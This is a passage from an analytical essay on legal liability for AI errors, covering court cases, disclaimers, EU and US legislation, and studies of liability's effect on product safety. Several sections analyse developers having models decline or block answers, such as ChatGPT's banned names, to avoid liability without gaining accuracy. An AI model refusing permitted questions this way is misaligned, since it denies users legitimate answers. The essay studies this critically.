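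That is a strong incentive to fix a known error permanently, which is harder with a model than with a web page. There is less incentive to prevent errors before anyone complains. The judges said a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained.

A company can also avoid liability by answering fewer questions. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) suggests that Google might remove AI Overviews in Germany if the ruling stands, and that chatbot companies might leave countries that adopt the same rule, since such answers are their whole service. Less drastically, Google could show no overview for searches that combine a company's name with "scam". This would protect honest publishers but also deprive users of accurate warnings about fraud.

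Google said in June that it would appeal the Munich ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Other German courts may not follow Munich in every respect. The law firm SKW Schwarz finds that a second German decision takes a different approach. According to the firm, both courts ask whether the output is the provider's own statement, and if it is, the provider largely loses the protection search engines have.

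### Complaints that Google allegedly ignored

Google's warnings have so far made no difference in the Delaware Superior Court case *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that he publicly complained in December 2023 about false statements from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. He says a Google employee contacted him but told him in February 2024 that her efforts to help had failed and that she had resigned.

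Starbuck complained again to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 outputs from the following weeks, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google does not claim that any of them are true.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that its warnings would stop any reasonable person from relying on the outputs. Judge Meghan Adams declined to consider the warnings yet because the court had no evidence of their wording, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. She noted that the court in *Walters* had ruled only after both sides had gathered such evidence. Delaware also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, so a claim there would not necessarily fail because the reader was sceptical, as Riehl was.

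Both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Walters could not show that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect the false summary. But Starbuck says he told Google about the problem and it did nothing, and the judge held that this could support a finding of malice. Google objected that the letters had gone to its lawyers, not its engineers. The judge answered that she could not assume, without evidence, that the legal department had no responsibility for the outputs.

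A developer that follows this reasoning will take complaints seriously, at least when they come from well-known people with lawyers. But it may choose the cheapest response, blocking answers about the person who complained, which would make the model no more reliable about anyone else. A private business like the timber yard has an easier case, because most US states require plaintiffs who are not public figures to prove only negligence. For such claims, what the developer did before the complaint also matters.

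The decision is weak evidence of whether Starbuck will win, because in Delaware a claim survives a motion to dismiss if success is merely possible. Judge Adams even let him rely on an output in which Google's AI supposedly admitted that its makers had designed it to harm him. The parties can now gather evidence, including evidence about the warnings. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck dropped his earlier suit over a Meta chatbot, so that suit will not settle the matter.

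### An airline and its own customer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a dispute between a deployer and a customer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page stating the actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

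British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was more trustworthy than another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

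Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but never gave the tribunal a copy. The tribunal therefore did not decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have defeated the claim. Its decision does not bind other courts.

The ruling gives a deployer a reason to correct its chatbot, but a warning might protect the deployer from liability nearly as well. A customer who had seen "check our fares page before you book" beside the chat window would find it harder to argue that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The deployer could also stop the chatbot from discussing refunds. A developer that supplied the model would bear the loss only if the deployer could pass it on, which standard terms usually prevent.

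### What US law allows a contract to exclude

US courts usually enforce clear disclaimers between businesses. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, lets a seller exclude implied warranties with a phrase such as "as is", or exclude the warranty of merchantability with a conspicuous clause that names it. The Code covers goods, and courts disagree about how far it applies to online software, but many use its rules as a guide.

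A business that has lost its warranty claim will also struggle to sue for negligence. Under the economic loss rule, a customer generally cannot use a negligence claim to recover purely financial losses that the contract already deals with. The rule would probably stop the furniture maker from avoiding the deployer's disclaimer by arguing that the supplier tool was carelessly built.

Many states treat serious misconduct differently. California voids contract terms that excuse a company from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury to others. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's supreme court held that this rule also applies to caps on damages for wilful injury, even in a contract between two businesses. The parties can still limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. A developer could therefore lose its cap if it deliberately harmed a customer,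 but probably not if its model was merely inaccurate.

Consumers have more ways to challenge a term. A court can refuse to enforce a term that is "unconscionable", meaning roughly that it is very one-sided and the weaker party had no real chance to bargain over it. Newman and Sawicki cite research finding that when consumers win with this argument, the clause was often in a company's standard form. They think some state courts might reject user indemnities as unconscionable or contrary to public policy.

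Consumer law still protects people against injury much better than against bad advice. The Uniform Commercial Code presumes that excluding damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, but it makes no such presumption about commercial losses. Some states, including Massachusetts, stop sellers from disclaiming implied warranties on consumer goods. The federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act prohibits companies that give a written warranty on a consumer product from disclaiming the implied ones, though companies can avoid this rule by not giving a written warranty. The Act applies to physical products, so it would cover a talking toy more clearly than a chatbot.

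When a defective product physically injures someone, a disclaimer generally does not defeat that person's tort claim. But a false answer may not count as a defective product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to continue where they concerned the design of its app, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions within it. A hallucination could count as either design or expression, because it is a false statement that results from how the company built the model.

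### The new EU rules on defective products

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) goes further than US law by expressly treating software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it is downloaded or used online. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers earlier ones.

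An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person. It also cannot rely on warnings alone because, according to the directive's preamble, a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

These rules cover only some kinds of harm, and only harm to individuals.

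| Loss | Could the directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong dose injures a clinic's patient | Yes | Personal injury |
| An AI agent deletes a family's photos | Yes | Destruction of private data |
| An AI agent deletes a company's customer records | No | Data for professional use |
| The furniture maker overpays by $10,000 | No | Purely financial loss to a company |
| A false report damages the timber yard's reputation | No | Reputation is not on the list |

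Even the patient might not win, because according to the preamble, information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of an e-book, for example. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

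A developer could argue that a wrong dose from a chatbot is also just information. The patient could answer that the software is the product, and that software that invents doses is unsafe. The patient's argument seems stronger, because the newspaper only carried someone's advice, whereas a model generates the answer itself. Until courts decide, developers cannot know how much liability they face for false medical answers. The patient would also have to show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court might accept that even a good model occasionally gets a dose wrong.

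The directive makes defects easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If a defect is likely but the product's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect exists unless the company shows otherwise. These rules partly address the problem De Chiara and colleagues described, that outsiders cannot see how much effort a developer has put into accuracy.

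The ban on disclaimers protects the injured person but not the deployer. If a developer's model is a defective component of a clinic's software, an injured patient can claim full compensation from either the software company or the developer. The two companies then divide the cost under national law. The directive expressly lets a small software supplier and its business customer agree that the customer will not seek reimbursement from the supplier. Larger developers may seek a similar result through a user indemnity, where national law permits it.

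EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025. The deadline matters to victims because a directive binds governments and does not by itself let one private party sue another. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot replace that law with the directive.

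The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Claims over financial losses and damaged reputations therefore remain mostly a matter for national courts, like the one in Munich.

### Proposals to restrict disclaimers in the United States

Newman and Sawicki want legislators to void the most one-sided terms and to penalise companies that combine several of them. They do not think clearer consent forms would help. They cite an experiment in which people who saw an unenforceable term became more likely to believe it was enforceable, so more disclosure could make bad terms more effective.

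For the same reason, they doubt that voiding terms is enough. California has voided most clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor since 1872, yet employers have kept using them, and workers who believe the clauses are valid may stay in their jobs. Some states now fine companies for each worker given such a clause. Newman and Sawicki suggest similar fines for AI companies, or a presumption that a company using void terms is liable.

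They also argue that banning one term at a time would achieve little. If a state banned only class-action waivers, a company could still exclude negligence claims and cap damages at $100. S. 2367, a bill that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in July 2025, has this weakness. It would create a right to sue over the misuse of personal data and void arbitration clauses and class-action waivers for those claims, but not damages caps.

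The plan is an academic proposal from August 2026 that states could adopt without waiting for Congress. Its biggest problem is that some of the terms it targets may be efficient. Unlimited liability could make the novelist in the earlier example pay for the clinic's much larger risk. Voiding a cap or a negligence waiver also would not create a promise of accuracy, so a customer with a purely financial loss would still need a legal claim, which the economic loss rule might block.

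The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would supply such a claim. It would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems, including for financial and reputational harm. Developers could not use contract terms to waive rights under the Act or unreasonably limit their liability. Because only unreasonable limits are barred, some caps could still be allowed, perhaps including one that a bank had accepted in exchange for a lower price.

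The AI LEAD Act and S. 2367 will each lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Critics of broad liability would say the AI LEAD Act invites expensive lawsuits over small losses. Polinsky and Shavell consider such lawsuits a poor way to improve safety when customers already punish bad products. Small developers could also find the legal costs harder to bear than OpenAI or Google would.

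A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. This kind of rule would help the timber yard, which is outside the contract, but not the furniture maker's claim against the company it signed with. It could also make a developer pay for harm that a deployer was better placed to prevent.

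To illustrate how much such changes might matter, suppose that customers bear $80 of every $100 of harm from false answers and outsiders bear the other $20. Suppose also that customers now recover 1 percent of their losses from the developer, and outsiders 10 percent.

| Rule | Developer pays customers | Developer pays outsiders | Developer's share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | $0.80 | $2 | 2.8% |
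| Full liability to outsiders | $0.80 | $20 | 20.8% |
| Weaker disclaimers, so customers recover 25% | $20 | $2 | 22% |
| Both changes | $20 | $20 | 40% |

The $1 million fix described earlier pays for itself through reduced liability alone once the developer bears 10 percent of the harm, so either change would be enough to justify it. But neither would lead the injurer in Shavell's example to take moderate care, which requires a share above 60 percent. Modest reforms would therefore mostly produce the cheapest and most effective fixes.

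User indemnities could remove even that incentive. If the developer had to pay outsiders the full $20 but recovered $15 of it from deployers, its share of the harm would fall from 20.8 percent to 5.8 percent, and the $1 million fix would no longer pay for itself. Deployers who had noticed the indemnity would then have a reason to demand a better model.

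## Whether bearing liability makes firms build more reliable products

A developer that had to pay for more of the harm from its model's errors would have more reason to make the $1 million fix. But it could also reduce its liability payments without making the model more reliable, for example by refusing to sell to hospitals or by blocking answers about anyone who complains. Economists have studied how firms choose between such responses, mostly in industries that make physical products.

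### Liability and research spending

In 1993 the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared what large US firms paid for product liability insurance in the 1980s with what they spent on research. Firms with higher liability costs tended to do more research. At the average level of cost, liability raised research intensity by 15 percent. The link was stronger for research on products than on production methods, as one would expect if firms were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. At very high liability costs, the effect turned negative.

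The study cannot show whether liability leads firms to do more research, because firms that do a lot of research may also attract more lawsuits. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, accepts that causality is hard to determine, and reports that industries with rapid technological change have high liability costs relative to sales. He also doubts that customers would always have chosen to pay for the extra safety.

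AI developers are probably at the low end of this range, since they bear so little of the harm from false answers. If the pattern held for them, somewhat more liability would lead them to do more research. But that research might not improve reliability, because a developer could spend the money on a faster model or a new video tool.

The liability of a product's users can also affect the firms that make it. Between 1985 and 2005, some US states capped what malpractice victims could receive for pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that patenting of medical instruments was about 14 percent lower where a cap applied. The drop came mostly after five years. It was much larger in fields such as surgery and orthopaedics, where patients sue often, than in dentistry. Patenting of non-medical measuring instruments, which the caps should not have affected,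 showed no such drop.

Galasso and Luo argue that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make a bad outcome less likely, and inventors respond to that demand. A cap on damages reduces the fear, which reduces the demand. They also expected a cap to have an opposite effect, because doctors with less to fear might try riskier devices that help patients more, but on average the first effect was larger.

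This is good evidence for part of the defenders' argument. Disclaimers leave losses with deployers, much as malpractice law leaves them with doctors, and a deployer that fears lawsuits may look for a more reliable model. But a surgeon knows that an injured patient can sue, whereas a deployer may never hear about a false report on a timber yard. Many of the inventors were also practising doctors who could design a better instrument themselves, but few deployers can retrain the model they use. They can, however, build tools to check its answers.

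### Suppliers that stopped supplying

The strongest evidence that liability can backfire concerns companies in roughly the same position as AI developers. In the 1980s, DuPont and other large chemical companies sold general-purpose materials to thousands of customers, a few of whom made medical implants. The suppliers' usual policy was to sell to implant makers but warn them that the suppliers were not responsible for testing the implants.

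The warning did not stop patients from suing. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and many of its patients sued DuPont, which still had money. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits. Suppliers then began to leave the implant market.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants to measure the effect on products that had not failed. Implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices after 1990. US firms cut back more than foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. Patenting of the materials did not fall, even at DuPont.

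In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the medical implants. Implant patenting began a gradual recovery four or five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but do not subtract the harm some of those devices might have caused.

They think AI suppliers could also withdraw, because suppliers are most likely to do so when harm is hard to predict and many of their customers are small firms that would go bankrupt if sued. A developer that sells to start-ups meets both conditions. Suppose a developer earns $5 million a year from clinics and expects $8 million in claims over wrong doses. A $4 million fix would cut the claims to $2 million, but the developer would still lose $1 million, so it would stop serving clinics. If it earned $10 million from them, it would make the fix and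 keep $4 million. Liability therefore improves products in markets that stay profitable after the developer pays for fixes and remaining claims, but it may drive developers out of other markets.

The comparison is limited because DuPont could do little about how Vitek designed a jaw implant, while an AI developer can make its own model more accurate. Liability is less likely to drive a firm out of a market when the firm can prevent the harm.

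### Studies that measured safety

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, come closer to measuring quality than studies of patents and research budgets do. They followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020, matching large groups of lawsuits to the firms' applications to sell new devices. Each group of lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. While it was active, the defendants became about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device of the type at issue. Other firms making the same type cut back about half as much. The firms did not cut back on other products, and launches of the affected type returned to normal around the second year after the litigation ended.

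A failing product could both cause lawsuits and lead a firm to pause new launches, so Galasso and Luo looked for something other than product failure that changed the number of lawsuits. Until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration kept millions of reports of device problems in a database that the public could not see. Lawyers search public reports for cases, so the hidden reports did not lead to lawsuits. Using this difference between public and hidden reports, they again found that litigation reduced new launches, by more than they had first estimated.

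The devices that firms did launch during litigation appeared safer. They had fewer reported injuries and deaths, and these made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Devices launched after the litigation did even better. The firms also filed more patents on safety features while the cases were active. But nobody knows how often doctors used each device, so some of the improvement could reflect lower use, or doctors not using the devices on their sickest patients.

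Some of the delay did nothing for safety. Galasso and Luo suspect that firms postponed redesigns because a lawyer could present the new version as proof that the old one was defective. An AI developer might hesitate to fix a known fault for the same reason, though developers update their models so often that one more change would attract less attention.

The older studies that Polinsky and Shavell rely on found no such gain. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims and legal defence in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, yet the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly than it had before. Lawsuits over the diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine rose from about two a year at the end of the 1970s to 217 a year in the mid-1980s, but the vaccine did not change. In five case studies of vehicle safety problems, manufacturers acted mainly to protect their reputations and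 satisfy regulators. Liability was not necessary for any of the improvements, though it may have made some of them happen sooner.

In aviation, liability may even have caused accidents. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, find that rising liability costs cut sales of new small aircraft by 90 percent, so people kept flying old ones. They estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Similarly, an AI customer might stay with an old or free model if liability made the better one too expensive. This effect would probably be smaller than in aviation, because developers withdraw old models from their own services, whereas a plane can fly for decades.

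These results seriously undermine the assumption that liability always improves products. But pilots care a great deal about crash risk, and regulators inspect aircraft closely, so lawsuits had less to add. In *The Law and Economics of Products Liability*, Hylton (2013) argues that liability is most useful where customers can see a product's benefits but not its risks. Chatbots fit that description well, because their answers are obviously useful but the false ones look just like the true ones.

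Publicity can sometimes lead firms to make safer products even when courts don't hold them liable. In *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, Galasso and Luo describe a series of radiation accidents with CT scanners. The courts cleared the manufacturers because hospitals had set the machines up wrongly, but press coverage made doctors and the public more aware of radiation, and the industry developed more technology to reduce it. Publicity is unlikely to have this effect for harms that don't make news, such as a company overpaying for timber.

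### What happens to the user's care

Aircraft also provide a rare test of whether compensation makes users careless. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small planes more than 18 years old. A manufacturer could do little to change a plane's design by the time it reached that age, so any change in accidents had to come mainly from its owners and pilots.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. Once owners lost the right to sue, the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent, according to the published estimate Tabarrok cites in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Part of the fall came from owners flying these planes less often, especially at night. Owners were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

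The finding supports Priest's point that a disclaimer can make users more careful. The effect could be larger for AI than for aircraft, because a pilot wants to avoid a crash even if the manufacturer will pay for it, while a business that expects full compensation for a $10,000 loss has no financial reason to prevent it. The effect could also be smaller, because a pilot can avoid much of the danger by not flying in bad weather, while a user often cannot recognise a false answer without redoing the work. The study deliberately holds aircraft design constant, so it cannot show how manufacturers would have designed new planes without liability.

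### Fewer errors or fewer answers

A device maker that has been sued can avoid liability for new products by not launching any. An AI developer can similarly avoid liability for wrong answers by having its model decline to answer some questions. The table gives invented results for a model that answers 1,000 questions about people and businesses, and for three ways of halving its errors.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are correct |
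|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 700 | 300 | 0 | 70% |
| Blocks half the questions at random | 350 | 150 | 500 | 70% |
| Declines when unsure | 660 | 150 | 190 | 81% |
| Knows more | 850 | 150 | 0 | 85% |

Only the last model can answer more questions correctly than the original. The model that declines to answer when its confidence is low is still an improvement, because it avoids 150 wrong answers and loses only 40 correct ones. Blocking loses 350 correct answers, and the answers customers still get are no more reliable than before.

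A developer that owes $100 for each wrong answer saves $15,000 by making any of the three changes. Liability therefore gives it no reason to prefer the model that knows more, and its choice depends on what each change costs. If the developer earns 10 cents per correct answer, blocking costs it $35 in lost sales, while teaching a model more facts can cost millions.

A developer sells answers, so it would have difficulty escaping liability for errors in general by blocking them. But if liability arises only when a particular person complains, the developer can easily escape it by blocking answers about them, because almost nobody else will ask about that person.

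### What AI developers changed under legal pressure

The clearest example is ChatGPT's list of forbidden names. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed the misconduct. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), OpenAI settled in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements within his 28-day deadline. By mid-2023, ChatGPT was ending any conversation in which it would have produced his name.

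In late 2024 users found other names with the same effect. They included Jonathan Turley, a law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal, and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert who had written about how to make OpenAI delete his data.

The evidence that legal pressure led OpenAI to block names is strong for Hood and weaker for the rest. OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the names. Turley said he had not sued, and the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain, who was also on the list, had made no known complaint. Mark Walters had sued, but his name was not blocked. OpenAI said it had blocked the name David Mayer by mistake, and removed the block. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* accuses Ars Technica of presenting speculation as knowledge, but agrees that blocking names may be the cheapest way to avoid legal threats.

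The blocks reduced the number of answers ChatGPT gave without making them more accurate. They did not apply to OpenAI's developer interface, which suggests that the company had added a filter to its chatbot rather than changed the model. A deployer's product could presumably still have repeated the story about Hood. The filter also affected people who had never complained. Ars Technica points out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

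The link between litigation and filters against copying song lyrics is better documented. Music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023, and in January 2025 a federal judge in California approved an agreement in which the company promised to keep its existing guardrails and apply them to new models. The agreement therefore mainly prevented Anthropic from dropping them. The guardrails reduce infringement, as the publishers wanted, but they don't make a model more accurate about anything else. Filters of this kind can also cause errors, as when GPT-4 wrongly labeled public-domain books as copyrighted.

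It is too early to tell how the Munich ruling will affect Google's AI Overviews. Google changed its overviews about the two publishers who sued, but it has little reason to redesign the whole feature while it challenges the ruling. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that AI search tools will become cautious and stop naming businesses that are easy to confuse with others. If so, a business with a common name would avoid false accusations but also lose customers who might have found it through AI search.

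In one disputed case, ChatGPT's answers became more accurate, but probably not because of the law. ChatGPT had falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he was a convicted child murderer serving 21 years. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint in March 2025, and its *AI hallucinations* argues that EU law requires companies to keep personal data accurate. In an earlier dispute over a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI had said that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

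ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer by the time noyb announced its complaint, because an update had enabled it to search the web (AFP, in Dawn, 2025). The complaint therefore cannot have caused the change. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to add web search, which makes a chatbot more useful for many kinds of questions. noyb believes that the false information remains inside the model, in which case ChatGPT could repeat it whenever it answers without searching.

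### The missing measurement

How much a disclaimer or an indemnity affects a model's error rate is unknown. None of these studies measured it, and the research on AI contracts by Newman and Sawicki, Treude, De Chiara and colleagues, and Tsoy only surveys the terms or works out their effects in theory.

The effect of liability on the reliability of AI models would be hard to measure. Nearly every developer disclaims accuracy, so there are almost none that accept liability to compare them with, and a developer usually sells the same model under several contracts. Copyright indemnities look more promising to study, because the large developers introduced them within a few months of one another. A researcher could test whether models released afterwards copied less protected material, but could not easily separate the effect of the indemnities from that of the lawsuits against the developers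 themselves.

The EU's new product liability rules may provide a better test of whether liability makes models more reliable, because they cover personal injury but not a company's financial losses. If it does, errors that could injure people, such as those about drug doses, should start to fall faster than errors that would only lose a company money, such as those about timber suppliers. A researcher would have to count correct, wrong and declined answers separately, since a model that stopped answering questions about doses would also appear more reliable.
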